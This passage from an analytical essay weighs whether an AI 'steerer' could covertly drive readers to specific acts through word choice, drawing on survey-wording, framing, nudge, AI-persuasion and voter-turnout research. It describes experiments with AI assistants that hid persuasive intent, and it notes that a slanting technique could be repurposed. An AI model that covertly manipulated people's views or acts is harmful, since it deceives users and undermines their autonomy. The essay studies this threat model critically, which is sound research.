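Public life is the most plausible source of preparation. A council vote, an election or a petition comes with a date, place and list of options that everyone already knows, so the steerer may need to supply only one bit per person or less. But this limits the steerer to the options already available. It can try to tip a library vote that the council has scheduled for Tuesday, but to organize a sit-in by forty strangers, which no institution has scheduled, it would have to deliver the 25 bits itself.

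## How readers respond to a changed word, and how much they differ

Survey researchers have measured people's responses to changed words for decades, usually by asking random groups the same question in different wordings. Some of the effects are far larger than any the faint image patterns produced. Since 1973, the General Social Survey has asked Americans whether the country spends too much, too little or about the right amount on various programmes. In 1985, 19.8% of people asked about "welfare" answered "too little", compared with 65.2% of those asked about "assistance to the poor". Rasinski, in *The Effect of Question Wording on Public Support for Government Spending*, also found a gap of 40 percentage points in 1986.

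### When a new word changes the question

Rasinski suggests that a change of wording leads people to think about something else, and doubts that the word "welfare" persuades them of anything. "Welfare" may bring to mind wasteful programmes and undeserving recipients, while "the poor" brings to mind people in need. If so, respondents given different wordings answered different questions, and someone could consistently want more spending on one and less on the other. That makes the most famous wording effect a poor example of lexical steering, which requires that the claims stay the same. An assistant that called the library plan "a cut to children's services" might also get a strong reaction, but mostly because it had changed the subject.

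Rasinski also analysed smaller changes in wording. In 1985, 20.8% of people thought the country spent too little on "assistance to big cities", while 45.7% thought it spent too little on "solving the problems of big cities". Replacing "assistance to the poor" with "caring for the poor" in 1984 raised the figure only from 64.1% to 69.6%. Similar additions to the questions on health, education and the environment had no consistent effect over the three years of the experiment, and neither did replacing "the military, armaments and defense" with "national defense". Anyone choosing among these wordings would have had trouble predicting which ones would change people's answers.

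### Saved or dead

Gain-loss framing comes closer to a pure change of words. In the classic problem, a disease threatens 600 people. One programme will save 200 of them for certain, and the other has a one-in-three chance of saving everyone but otherwise saves no one. People tend to choose the certain option. But when the same two options are described in terms of deaths, so that the certain one becomes "400 people will die", they tend to gamble.

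*Risky-choice framing effects persist when option descriptions are matched and complete* (DeKay, 2026) tested this on 1,697 American adults, using scenarios about a disease, a drought, an investment and a wildfire. With the usual wording, participants chose the gamble 23.8% of the time in the "saved" version and 47.5% of the time in the "die" version, a gap of 23.7 points.

The usual wording, "200 people will be saved", leaves out the other 400, and some readers may take it to mean "at least 200". DeKay therefore also tested complete descriptions, such as "200 people are saved and 400 people are not saved", and the gap shrank to about 10 points (25.0% against 34.9%). Earlier studies, most of them smaller, had typically found no gap with complete descriptions.

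DeKay also varied which outcomes the descriptions mentioned, and this mattered much more than the choice between "saved" and "die". People chose the gamble 11.3% of the time when the certain option mentioned only the survivors and the gamble only its chance of failure, and 82.3% of the time when the certain option mentioned only the deaths and the gamble only its chance of success. Other combinations reversed the usual effect, with people gambling more in the "saved" version. Choosing which facts to mention is a powerful way to influence people, but it isn't lexical steering.

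The table lists these results in order of size. The third column shows how much information a single answer gives about which wording was used, assuming the two wordings were equally likely.

| Wordings compared | Gap | Bits per answer | What else differs |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Assistance to the poor" and "welfare", 1985 (Rasinski) | 45 pp | 0.16 | Which programmes people think of |
| "Solving the problems of big cities" and "assistance to big cities", 1985 (Rasinski) | 25 pp | 0.05 | A stated purpose |
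| "Saved" and "die", usual descriptions (DeKay) | 24 pp | 0.04 | Which outcomes the description includes |
| "Saved" and "die", complete descriptions (DeKay) | 10 pp | 0.008 | No stated fact |
| "Caring for the poor" and "assistance to the poor", 1984 (Rasinski) | 5.5 pp | 0.002 | Very little |

In these five comparisons, the effect gets smaller as the two texts come closer to making the same claims. This is only suggestive, because the comparisons come from different kinds of question. Still, it suggests that a steerer would have weaker effects, because the strict definition allows only the kinds of change in the bottom two rows.

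Even so, 0.008 bits is about seven times what the faintest image patterns conveyed. At that rate, someone who knew the code would need about 3,000 answers, rather than 22,000, to recover the 25 bits of the library instruction. The figure probably overstates the steerer's influence. DeKay designed the two options to be equally good on average, so people had little besides the wording to help them choose, whereas a resident deciding about a library has other reasons to consider.

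Reading more might also weaken the effect of wording. In *Information Access and Gain-Loss Framing in Six Large Language Models*, Chandramouli and Gernand (2026) let 198 students open up to four cards with further details before choosing. Students who opened none or one chose the safe option 69% of the time in the gain scenarios and 49% in the loss scenarios, while those who opened more showed no clear gap. However, the experiment can't show that the extra reading caused this difference, because the students decided how much to read, and the gain and loss scenarios were about different topics and came in a fixed order.

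AI systems already change the tone of what people read. In *How Much Content Do LLMs Generate That Induces Cognitive Bias in Users?* (2025), Alessa, Lakshminarasimhan and colleagues had four older models summarize product reviews and news interviews. About 22% of the summaries differed in sentiment from the original, most often because a model had made a positive or negative text neutral. As a possible remedy, they made negative words less likely at each step of generation, and a steerer could use the same technique to slant a text. They assumed that a change of tone would influence readers but did not measure this.

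### The dispute over nudges

Framing is one of many techniques that behavioural scientists call nudges, which change how a choice is presented and are supposed to leave people's options and incentives alone. *The effectiveness of nudging* (Mertens, Herberz and colleagues, 2022) combined 447 effects from 212 publications and found an average of d = 0.43. Here d is the difference between two groups' averages divided by the standard deviation, which measures how much individuals vary within a group. By convention, 0.43 is a small to medium effect.

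Journals publish successes more readily than failures, which inflates such averages. Maier, Bartoš and colleagues (2022), in *No evidence for nudging after adjusting for publication bias*, reanalysed the same data with a method that estimates how many failures are missing. The average fell to 0.04, or to 0.11 when they used only the most precise result from each study. For nudges that give people information, probably the category closest to wording, it fell from 0.25 to 0.00. Hardaker, Asanov and colleagues (2026) reached a similar conclusion about attempts to change climate-related behaviour without incentives, in *No evidence that nonincentivized behavioral interventions effectively mitigate climate change after adjusting for publication bias*.

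Although the average effect is near zero, Maier and colleagues note that the effects vary enough for some nudges to work. Replication Index's *What is the Effect of Nudging?* (2026) puts the standard deviation of the true effects in Maier and colleagues' model at 0.3. If the effects follow a bell curve around 0.04, as the model assumes, about 45% of nudges push people in the wrong direction. Replication Index questions that assumption because 91% of the observed effects are positive. It argues that the data are equally consistent with most nudges doing a little good, a few doing a lot and hardly any backfiring.

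The two interpretations have different consequences for a steerer. If Maier and colleagues are right, even professional nudge designers do little better than chance at predicting the direction of an effect. If Replication Index is right, designers usually get the direction right but can't reliably predict the size. Either way, these are average effects that vary between nudges, and readers also vary in how they respond to the same nudge.

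Many of the nudges in these averages also have nothing to do with words. Simmons, Nelson and Simonsohn (2022) point out in *Meaningless Means #1* that the largest food effect came from a cafeteria where customers ate more pasta when they were served 50% more of it. They also discuss an experiment mostly about wording, in which canteens in four countries labelled the vegetarian option "dish of the day". Overall, 15.5% of students chose it with the label and 12.7% without, but in Denmark a smaller share chose it with the label. The experimenters did not randomly assign students to the two groups, so even this small difference may not be due to the label.

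The most useful figures for a steerer with a large audience come from government trials, which are less exposed to selective publication. *RCTs to Scale* (DellaVigna and Linos, 2022) collected 126 trials covering 23 million people, including every trial run by two of the largest "nudge units" in the United States. Nudges in academic journals raised the rate of the desired act by 8.7 percentage points on average, but those from the nudge units raised it by only 1.4. DellaVigna and Linos attribute about 70% of the difference to selective publication. An effect of 1.4 points may be well worth having for a government that sends out a million letters, but it is almost useless for predicting what any one recipient will do.

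### AI that helps people write

Experiments with AI writing assistants have shifted people's opinions without most of them noticing, so they look like strong evidence for covert steering. An early one, *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views* (Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues, 2023), asked 1,506 people to write a short post on whether social media is good for society. Some wrote alone. The others had an assistant, built on the language model GPT-3, that suggested continuations whenever they paused. The model had a hidden instruction to explain either why social media is good or why it is bad. The researchers inserted a second instruction just before the writer's latest sentence, because the model otherwise tended to follow the writer's own opinion.

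*Writing with AI help can shift your opinions* (Waldron, 2023) reports that people who wrote with an AI assistant were twice as likely as those writing alone to produce a paragraph that agreed with the assistant's side. They were also more likely to express that opinion in a survey afterwards.

*Biased AI Writing Assistants Shift Users' Attitudes on Societal Issues* (Williams-Ceci, Naaman and colleagues, 2026) extended this to subjects such as the death penalty and voting rights for felons, in two experiments with 2,582 people. Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues* reports that people with the biased assistant ended up almost half a point closer to its position on a five-point scale from "no" to "yes", a little less than an eighth of the scale's length. Even people who accepted none of the suggestions shifted toward its position. About three quarters called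 the suggestions "reasonable and balanced", and warning people about the bias, before or after they wrote, did not reduce the effect.

This is good evidence that people can miss a slant in an AI system's output, just as the players in the picture game missed the chatbot's odd vocabulary. It is much weaker evidence about the effect of word choice, because the suggestions contained opinions and arguments. After one participant typed "In my view", the assistant proposed that the death penalty should be illegal because it violates the constitutional ban on cruel and unusual punishment. A steerer that could only choose between "death penalty" and "capital punishment" could not make such a claim or give a reason for it.

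Writing also seems to strengthen the effect. Williams-Ceci and colleagues found a smaller effect when they presented the suggestions as fixed text. They think people come to hold an opinion partly because they have written it down themselves. Most of a steerer's readers would be asking questions or reading answers, so the smaller effect is the better guide to how they would respond.

### How much of persuasion is content

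The best way to compare the effects of wording and content would be an experiment that varied each while holding the other constant. No one seems to have done this on a large scale with chatbots, but two studies by overlapping teams come fairly close.

In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues had 76,977 British adults talk with one of 19 language models about one of 707 political issues. Participants rated their agreement with a statement from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation, which lasted nine minutes on average. The researchers randomly gave the model one of eight instructions, such as to tell stories, appeal to moral values, present facts and evidence, or simply be as persuasive as possible. They compared participants' final opinions with those of a control group that had no persuasive conversation.

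The instruction to present facts and evidence moved opinions the most, by 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for the simple instruction to be persuasive. Recasting the argument in moral terms, which depends more on how a case is put, moved opinions less than the simple instruction. Tailoring the message to personal data added less than a point.

Hackenburg and colleagues also counted the checkable factual claims in the conversations. Across the eight instructions, each additional claim was associated with about 0.3 points more persuasion. This is a correlation, because they randomized the instructions and not the number of claims. An instruction that produces more claims may also produce longer or more confident answers. Still, the number of claims explained 44% of the variation in persuasion across all conditions, and 75% for the models that AI companies had trained for general use.

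In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026), Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues set AI systems against elite debaters, including four world champions. The AI won easily. Even after the debaters had practised against it for a day and seen what it would have written in their place, it moved opinions by 4.1 points more than they did.

The researchers then had the AI write messages of about 55 words, down from 294, and wait about a minute and a half before each reply, as the debaters did on average. Its advantage over the coached debaters fell to 0.0 points, with a 95% confidence interval from −1.7 to +1.6. The number of factual claims per conversation fell from about 37 to 12. People rated the slower AI's arguments as weaker and felt they had learnt less from it, but their ratings of how well it understood them fell only about half as much.

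If the AI's advantage had come from superhuman skill at choosing words, it should have kept some of that advantage in short messages. The AI may have had this skill and lost something else under the limits, which changed length, speed and the number of claims all at once. But Hackenburg and colleagues also checked vocabulary more directly by counting three kinds of words that affect how certain a speaker sounds: hedges such as "perhaps", boosters such as "definitely" and maximizers such as "completely". The AI used fewer of all three than the human persuaders did, and adjusting for them did not reduce its advantage.

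These results suggest that content persuades people more than wording does, at least in short political conversations with current systems. They don't rule out an effect of wording. The slowed-down AI still moved opinions by nearly 10 points with a dozen claims, and neither study tested how far opinions would have moved if the AI had made the same claims in duller words. A future system trained to choose words might do it better than these systems did, but it would presumably also be better at choosing arguments, which already seem to have a much larger effect.

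### Different readers, different meanings

The effects described so far are averages, and the precision objection is about the differences between readers that averages conceal. One source of these differences is that people do not mean quite the same things by the same words. In *Latent Diversity in Human Concepts* (2023), Marti, Wu and colleagues asked people to judge how similar various animals and politicians are and which features they have. From the answers, they estimated that at least ten to thirty measurably different versions of a concept exist, even for common nouns. People were mostly unaware of this and tended to overestimate how many others shared their version.

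Wang and Bi's *Idiosyncratic Tower of Babel* (2021) compared how 20 adults understood 90 words, using ratings of meaning and brain scans. The adults differed more over abstract words than over concrete ones, so readers probably agree more about "mug" than about "freedom" or "fairness". With only 20 people the estimates are rough, but the direction of the difference matters for steering because much political vocabulary is abstract.

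Both experiments measured differences in meaning, but neither tested whether those differences lead people to react differently to a sentence. Two people with different concepts of a penguin can still follow a sign to the penguin house. The experiments make premise P2, that the same wording affects readers differently, more plausible, but they don't establish it.

### What an average can hide

Suppose that "shut" makes 60% of residents think worse of the library plan by some amount d, and makes the other 40% think better of it by the same amount, perhaps because it sounds decisive to them. The average shift is

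0.6 × d + 0.4 × (−d) = 0.2d.

If every resident's opinion moves by d = 5 points on a 100-point scale, 60% in the intended direction and 40% the other way, the town's average opinion moves by only 1 point. The standard deviation of the individual shifts is about 0.98d, almost five times the average shift. More generally, if a share p of readers moves by d in the intended direction and the rest move by d the other way, the average shift is (2p − 1)d, which is zero at an even split.

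How much this variation matters depends on the steerer's goal. If the goal is only to lower the plan's average approval, the steerer still gets a fifth of the effect it would have had on a uniform audience. Turning both undecided councillors against the plan is harder. If they are like the other residents and respond independently, "shut" has a 0.6 × 0.6 = 36% chance of moving both in the intended direction and a 64% chance of moving at least one the wrong way.

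Average results from experiments usually can't show whether a changed word moves some people one way and others the opposite way. DeKay gave each person only one version of the wording. With complete descriptions, people chose the gamble 25% of the time in the "saved" version and 35% in the "die" version. If we treat these as shares of people for simplicity, "die" could convert 10% of people to the gamble and put nobody off it, or convert 35% and put off 25%. Both would give exactly the same percentages, as would anything in between. DeKay warns against assuming that such comparisons between groups hold for individuals.

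The larger the gap between responses to two wordings, the fewer people could have responded in the opposite direction. With "welfare" and "assistance to the poor", at least 45% of people would have changed their answer in the usual direction, and at most 20% in the opposite one. The precision objection is therefore weaker for wordings with big effects, but those wordings also tend to change the claim.

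Comparing groups of people gives a partial view of the differences. Rasinski found several cases in which a change of wording affected one group much more than another, and a few in which it appeared to have opposite effects:

- In 1985, 67.9% of conservatives thought the country spent too little on "dealing with drug addiction", but only 43.9% thought so about "drug rehabilitation". Among moderates the figures were almost the same, at 65.5% and 64.0%.
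- In 1984, replacing "mass transportation" with "improving mass transportation" raised the share answering "too little" from 25.5% to 35.8% among people who had not finished high school. Among people who had attended college, it lowered the share from 45.6% to 32.4%.
- In 1985, replacing "the environment" with "improving and protecting the environment" lowered the share from 66.8% to 56.5% among moderates and hardly changed it among conservatives.

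Some of these differences are probably flukes. Rasinski looked for differences by sex, education and political views on up to 15 issues in three years, over a hundred combinations in all. At the usual threshold for significance, about five would pass by chance, and Rasinski reports only about twice that many. In the abstract of the published version, Rasinski concludes that the differences between types of respondent showed "no consistent pattern". Less educated people, for instance, were not generally easier to sway.

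This supports premise P3, that a steerer can't predict the differences, more than it supports P2. If the differences are real, knowing someone's education or politics barely helps predict how they will react to the next word. If the differences are mostly noise, readers may be more alike than the examples suggest, and the steerer's main problem is that the average effect is small.

People seem to respond more uniformly to messages that make claims. Digital Watch's *Biased AI suggestions shift societal attitudes* reports that the assistants in Williams-Ceci and colleagues' experiments consistently influenced people of all leanings across political topics. An argument gives everyone the same reason, even if some find it more convincing than others, whereas a word's connotation depends on what each reader associates with it.

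### One message for everyone

To see what a steerer can do with a single wording for all its readers, split each reader's response to a word into two parts:

response of reader i = c + uᵢ

Here c is the average response, and uᵢ is reader i's departure from it, which averages to zero over the audience. A steerer that sends everyone the same word can use c to move the audience as a whole, but each reader's response also includes uᵢ, whose direction the steerer did not choose. In the 60–40 example, c is only 0.2d, while uᵢ is 0.8d for the majority and −1.2d for the minority.

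Plain speech works well on a mixed audience because c is large compared with uᵢ. Forty residents may have different ideas of what a library is for, but "come to the library at seven on Tuesday" will bring the willing ones to the same place at the same time because they interpret the place, day and hour alike.

A steerer choosing between near-synonyms can vary only tone and associations, so its effect on a whole audience is limited by how far readers share those. Readers do share some, since the gap between "welfare" and "assistance to the poor" would be smaller if each American's reaction to "welfare" were purely personal. A steerer could look for words whose associations are widely shared but don't amount to a new claim. Judging by the few cases in which experimenters kept the facts almost the same, it might find effects of 5 or 10 points when people have little other information, and smaller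 effects when they have more.

The limit applies when everyone gets the same message. If the steerer could tell which residents belong to the 60% and which to the 40%, it could write "shut" to the first group and "close" to the second. The second group would then not move the wrong way, and the average shift would triple from 0.2d to 0.6d.

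## From a changed attitude to a specific act

A resident whose opinion of the library plan has moved just as the steerer wished may still do nothing about it. People often fail to do even what they firmly intend to do. Psychologists call this the intention-behaviour gap, and they have measured it in randomized experiments.

### How much of a changed intention reaches behaviour

Webb and Sheeran (2006), in *Does changing behavioural intentions engender behavior change?*, combined 47 experiments that significantly strengthened people's intentions to do something and then measured their behaviour. Intentions changed by d = 0.66 on average, but behaviour by only d = 0.36. If both measures follow a bell curve, the average treated person scored higher than about 75% of untreated people on intention, but only about 64% on behaviour. With no effect, both figures would be 50%.

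Behaviour therefore moved a little more than half as far as intention. This fraction varies a lot between the reviews collected in *Attitudes, Intentions and Behavior Change* (Conner and Norman, 2025). In 11 experiments on exercise, a change of 0.45 in intention came with a change of 0.15 in behaviour, a third as much. In 87 tests of treatments that changed attitudes, intention changed by 0.47 and behaviour by 0.38, about four fifths as much.

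The fractions could be too high or too low. Webb and Sheeran included only experiments in which intentions clearly changed, which favours those that overestimated the change by chance, so the gap between intention and behaviour may look wider than it is. But a treatment can also change behaviour without changing intentions. In 15 other experiments, intentions hardly changed (d = 0.07), but behaviour changed by 0.20. If treatments generally change behaviour that much without changing intentions, the additional 0.59 in intention brought only an additional 0.16 in behaviour, or about a quarter as much. This comparison is crude because the two sets of experiments differed in other ways.

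For lexical steering, it matters more that the researchers had already chosen the act. Conner and Norman distinguish a goal intention, such as getting fit, from a behavioural intention, such as exercising at least five times a week, and their review is about behavioural intentions. The attitudes they discuss are also attitudes towards doing something, such as avoiding red meat. The measured losses therefore leave out an earlier step, in which a resident who thinks worse of the council's plan forms a view about signing the petition.

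Even people's attitudes towards an act are a poor guide to whether they will do it. Across 426 studies the correlation was about 0.30, so differences in attitude account for about 9% of the variation in behaviour. On the bell-curve assumption, a person's behaviour carries about 0.07 bits of information about their attitude. If a word influences behaviour only through that attitude, and the attitudes the steerer produces vary about as much as attitudes usually do, then by the data-processing inequality the behaviour can't carry more information than that about the word.

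Intentions predict behaviour better, but they have to last until it is time to act. In one study that Conner and Norman describe, the correlation between intention and behaviour was 0.60 among people with stable intentions and 0.27 among people with less stable ones. Intentions also predict behaviour less well when the act is difficult or conflicts with other goals. Occupying a library is considerably harder than signing a petition, and more likely to conflict with other plans.

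### Chatbots that ask for a signature

AI can nevertheless get people to act. Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues ran two experiments with 14,779 adults in the United Kingdom, reported in *Artificial Intelligence Can Persuade People to Take Political Actions* (2026). They randomly assigned each participant one of eight real petitions, on subjects such as nuclear disarmament, electoral reform and the treatment of pigs. Most participants then discussed the petition with a leading AI model, while about a fifth talked with one about something neutral, such as recycling or artificial sweeteners. The conversations averaged seven minutes.

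Afterwards, all participants could sign the petition by opening it, entering their name and email address, agreeing to receive emails from the organization behind it and clicking a button. The researchers counted only those who completed every step. Talking with the persuasive AI raised the share who signed by 12.8 percentage points in the first experiment and by 19.7 in the second. It also raised the share of their bonus that participants gave to the organization by 4.9 percentage points in the first experiment.

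The results don't fit well with the idea that the conversations led people to sign the petition by changing their minds. The first experiment had 15 combinations of AI model and type of conversation, and the combinations that most increased support for the petition were not the ones that most increased signing. The correlation between the two effects was 0.05 in that experiment and 0.18 in the second, which compared eight persuasion strategies. Neither correlation was distinguishable from zero.

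Facts had done the most to change opinions in the earlier experiments on political conversation. They changed opinions here too, but were no better than other approaches at getting signatures. In the first experiment, models instructed to provide information about the issue raised support for the petition by 0.20 standard deviations, compared with 0.07 for models with other instructions. But they raised signing by 12 points, compared with 13 for the others. People's sense of having learnt something had a correlation of 0.87 with the effect on support and −0.15 with the effect on signing. In the second experiment, the instruction to provide information was among the best for changing attitudes and the worst for getting signatures.

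Correlations based on 15 and 8 data points are imprecise, and by the usual formula the second could be anywhere from about −0.6 to 0.8. They also compare versions of the conversation, not individuals, so they don't show that someone's opinion of a petition is unrelated to whether she signs it. The two are clearly related, because the effect on signing was concentrated among people who had supported the petition from the start, while the effect on attitudes was concentrated among people who had not. Hackenburg and colleagues relate this to a distinction political scientists draw between persuading people and mobilizing them. In the library example, turning undecided residents against the plan and getting its opponents to act would be separate tasks, and success at the first would be little evidence of success at the second.

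### Chatbots against professional fundraisers

In the project that set AI against elite debaters, Hackenburg and colleagues also tested it against professional canvassers. They hired 18 from AppcoUK, a firm that had raised £824,297 for the charity Save the Children between 2016 and 2023. The canvassers earned £140 an hour and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. Each of 2,888 participants had a text conversation with a canvasser, with the model Claude Opus 4.6, or with an AI that discussed only a non-political subject. Participants could then give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children.

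Compared with the control group, people who had talked with a canvasser gave about 7 pence more, and people who had talked with the persuasive AI gave about 21 pence more. The AI got a larger share of people to give (by 6 percentage points) and also got larger gifts from those who gave. About four and a half months later, the researchers offered participants another £1, and neither the canvassers nor the AI had a detectable effect. The conversations seem to have led to a single gift without making people lastingly more generous to the charity.

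### What the chatbots were free to do

These experiments rule out the view that people are too stubborn for an AI to move them to act. They also resemble the feared covert steering in one respect, since the models in the petition experiments were told not to reveal that they were trying to persuade. But the models had to get a signature on a named petition, and they could argue for it in any words they liked. The survey then showed each participant the form, which left only a yes-or-no decision, a choice that takes at most one bit to specify.

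The eight strategies in the second experiment varied widely. One appealed to empathy and moral outrage, another asked people to imagine regretting that they hadn't signed, and another helped them plan when, where and how they would sign. All eight raised signing, by between 16.2 and 23.7 points. The most effective let the model combine all the others, and helping people to plan came second, at 21.2 points. Perhaps their effects differed so little because all the strategies pressed for the same specific act. The experiments can't confirm this, because no condition had a model speak warmly of the cause without mentioning the petition.

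The acts also demanded little of participants, as Hackenburg and colleagues point out. Signing took about a minute, the largest possible gift in the canvassing study was £1, and participants were paid for their attention. We can't tell from these results how many people an AI could talk into something that takes an evening or risks arrest.

Lexical steering can't use any of the eight strategies as the models used them, because it isn't allowed to add a request, a fact or a plan. Its best chance of producing a specific act is with one like voting, which most registered voters already think well of and which campaigns and officials constantly ask them to do. If a change of wording can produce any specific act, it should be able to get people to vote.

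### "Be a voter"

The closest test of how one word affects one act is probably *Motivating voter turnout by invoking the self* (Bryan, Walton and colleagues, 2011). The researchers gave people one of two versions of a ten-question survey about an upcoming election. One version asked, for instance, how important it was to them "to be a voter", and the other how important it was "to vote". The versions were otherwise the same. Bryan and colleagues expected the noun to work better because it presents voting as a way of becoming a certain kind of person.

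In the first experiment, with 34 people, the noun raised interest in registering to vote from 3.4 to 4.4 on a five-point scale. The other two experiments took place just before elections and used official records to check who had voted. Among 88 Californians in the 2008 presidential election, 95.5% of those who got the noun voted, compared with 81.8% of those who got the verb. Among 214 people in New Jersey's 2009 election for governor, the figures were 89.9% and 79.0%.

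Effects of 11 to 14 percentage points would be surprisingly large for such a small change. *A field experiment shows that subtle linguistic cues might not affect voter behavior* (Gerber, Huber and colleagues, 2016) cites earlier research showing that a letter encouraging people to vote raises turnout by about half a point, and a phone call from a volunteer by about three. The samples were also small. If the two groups of Californians were equal in size, as the percentages suggest, 42 of 44 people voted in one and 36 of 44 in the other, a difference of six people.

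Gerber and colleagues repeated the test by telephone with 4,468 registered voters before the 2014 primary elections in Michigan, Missouri and Tennessee. Turnout was 30.1% with the noun and 31.1% with the verb. The 95% confidence interval for the noun's advantage was −3.8 to +1.8 percentage points. People who heard the noun gave more favourable answers about voting on seven of the ten questions. The wording may therefore have changed attitudes without changing turnout, but the two groups answered slightly different questions, so their attitudes may not have differed at all.

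The researchers also called two other groups. One answered a question about grocery shopping, and 29.4% of its members voted. The other heard one short question that gave the day of the election and mentioned that many people were expected to vote. This raised turnout by 2.1 points over the grocery group, compared with an average of 1.1 for the two long surveys. That difference could easily be chance, but the results show no sign that the carefully chosen noun did better than a plain reminder.

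### The original authors' reply

Bryan, Walton and Dweck, three of the four original authors, objected in *Psychologically authentic versus inauthentic replication attempts* (2016) that the replication had used the wrong kind of election. According to their theory, people want to be "voters" when an important election is in the news. Nearly half of the 2014 primaries were uncontested, and fewer than a tenth were competitive enough to attract much attention.

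Gerber's team then ran a second replication with 3,078 people in the 2015 elections for governor in three states and for mayor of Houston. Again they found no benefit from the noun. Bryan, Yeager and O’Brien (2019), in *Replicator degrees of freedom allow publication of misleading failures to replicate*, reanalysed the data and came to the opposite conclusion. They objected to two choices in particular:

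- The replicators had surveyed people from three days before the election until the polls closed, whereas the original experiments had stopped early on election morning. Some people must have answered after they had voted, or too late to go. Among people surveyed the day before, the noun raised turnout by 5.8 points.
- The replicators' statistical model adjusted for 95 other variables, many of them closely related, which made its estimate unstable. Across 270 analyses that Bryan and colleagues considered reasonable, the median effect was 3.6 points. It was 2.9 across a wider set of 1,200, which included the replicators' choices.

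These criticisms are fair, but Bryan and colleagues drew up the list of reasonable analyses after a first look at the data, and they acknowledge that they are not impartial. Even their estimate is only about a third of the smaller original effect.

Gerber, Huber and Fang (2020), in *Voting behavior is unaffected by subtle linguistic cues*, report a third replication, designed to meet the objections. They chose the 2016 presidential election, surveyed people online the day before, and published their analysis plan in advance. Turnout was 75.9% with the noun and 78.5% with the verb. The table shows all five turnout comparisons.

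| Election | People compared | Turnout with "vote" | Change with "be a voter" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2008 presidential, California (Bryan and colleagues) | 88 | 82% | +14 pp |
| 2009 governor, New Jersey (Bryan and colleagues) | 214 | 79% | +11 pp |
| 2014 primaries, three states (Gerber and colleagues) | 4,468 | 31% | −1 pp |
| 2015 governors and mayor, four places (Gerber and colleagues) | 3,078 | 44% | −2 pp |
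| 2016 presidential, seven states (Gerber and colleagues) | 1,678 | 79% | −3 pp |

None of the three declines is statistically significant, so there is no reason to think that the noun discourages people from voting. The standard error in the 2016 experiment implies a 95% confidence interval from about −6.5 to +1.3 points, which excludes both the original effects and the 3.6 points from the reanalysis. In the three states where the race was close, the noun's estimated advantage was 0.8 points, with an interval from about −5 to +6.5. A small effect in close elections is still possible, but there is almost certainly no effect as large as those first reported.

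Even with the 11-point effect in New Jersey, each person's vote would have carried only about 0.016 bits of information about the wording. If the true effect were 1.8 points, the top of the interval in the 2014 experiment, each vote would carry about 0.0003 bits, a quarter of what the faintest image patterns conveyed.

This is only one pair of words, which people heard or read in a single survey. A very capable system might find a pair that works better. Still, psychologists chose this pair based on a theory and repeated it over ten questions to people who already knew what to do and when. The result contrasts sharply with the 13 to 20 points in the petition experiments, although going to a polling station takes more effort than filling in a form on a screen.

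### Which act, when and where

Most opinions aren't tied to an upcoming vote. A resident who has come to dislike the library plan could sign the petition, write to a councillor, complain to her neighbour, vote for someone else next time, borrow more books or do nothing. Her new opinion is consistent with all of these and may make several of them slightly more likely, but it doesn't determine which one she chooses.

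Researchers usually measure an attitude as a position on a single scale from bad to good. If a steerer could place a resident at any point it chose on a seven-point scale, and she then acted on that position without noise, the steerer would convey at most log₂ 7 ≈ 2.8 bits. The instruction to occupy the library takes about 25 bits. Making her dislike the plan more doesn't help, because the missing information is about what she should do.

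A steerer could try to shift several attitudes at once. A resident who dislikes the library plan, distrusts the councillors and admires sit-ins is more likely to join an occupation than to write a polite letter. This is the most promising way to narrow down the act through attitudes alone, but each shift is subject to the same losses, and even a perfect combination of attitudes would not specify a date and time, such as seven o'clock on Tuesday.

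Psychologists who want to help people act on their intentions ask them to form "if-then" plans that specify when, where and how they will act. The planning strategy in the petition experiment came from this technique. A resident might decide that if it is half past six on Tuesday, she will walk to the library. A lexical steerer has to leave these details to her. That does little harm if the steerer only wants more signatures on a petition that stays open for a month. But if forty residents each picked their own evening for a sit-in, most of them would be there alone.

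## From many separate acts to one joint act

Suppose a steerer wants twenty chosen people to do something on a particular day, and each has a 1% chance of doing it that day anyway. If they decide independently, the chance that all twenty do it is 0.01²⁰, or 10⁻⁴⁰. Doubling each person's chance to 2% raises the joint chance about a millionfold, to roughly 10⁻³⁴, which is still effectively zero. For an even chance that all twenty do it, the steerer would have to raise each person's chance to about 97%.

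If any twenty people out of ten million will do, the task is trivial, because about 100,000 of them will act without any steering.

Many joint acts fall between these extremes. People must turn up at the same place on the same day, but it doesn't matter who they are. Suppose each of the ten million has a 1% chance of staging a sit-in during the year, and picks one of 365 days and 1,000 places at random. The 100,000 protesters then scatter over 365,000 combinations of day and place, and the chance that twenty of them meet anywhere is about 10⁻²⁴. Doubling the number of protesters raises that chance only to about 10⁻¹⁸. A public call naming one day and one place could bring thousands of them together without making anybody keener to protest.

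These figures hold only if people decide independently, and often they don't. If shocking news moves all twenty people at once, the joint chance could be close to 1%. A steerer that wants a joint act therefore has to make people's decisions depend on the same thing, because it gains little by making each person slightly more willing.

### The coordinated attack problem

People also decide whether to join a risky act by guessing whether others will. Forty people who occupy a library might get the vote postponed, while one person who tries it will probably be asked to leave. Computer scientists study an extreme version of this difficulty, the coordinated attack problem, which Jim Gray formalized in 1978. According to *An Epistemic Analysis of Random Coordinated Attack* (2026), it was the first problem proved unsolvable in distributed computing, where separate machines must work together.

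Halpern and Moses (1990), in *Knowledge and Common Knowledge in a Distributed Environment*, describe two generals camped on hilltops on either side of an enemy. They win if they attack together, and whoever attacks alone loses. Neither will attack without being sure that the other will, and they can communicate only by a messenger whom the enemy might capture. On the night in question, the messenger always gets through:

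1. General A sends the message "Let's attack at dawn", and B receives it. A doesn't know that it arrived, so A won't attack yet.
2. B sends back a confirmation, and A receives it. Now A knows that B knows the plan. But B doesn't know that the confirmation arrived, and knows that A won't attack without it, so B won't attack either.
3. A confirms the confirmation. Now A is the one who doesn't know whether the last message arrived.

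More messages never help. Suppose k messages were too few but k + 1 were enough. The sender of the last message would attack without knowing whether it had arrived. Since the generals only attack together, the other general would have to attack even if the message hadn't arrived. The last message would then be unnecessary, so k messages would have been enough, which contradicts the assumption. Zero messages are too few, so no number is enough.

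What the generals lack is common knowledge, a fact that everyone knows, everyone knows that everyone knows, and so on without end. If E stands for "everyone knows that", a fact φ is common knowledge when

Eφ, EEφ, EEEφ, … are all true.

Each message adds at most one E. Halpern and Moses prove that messages which might go astray can never supply all of them.

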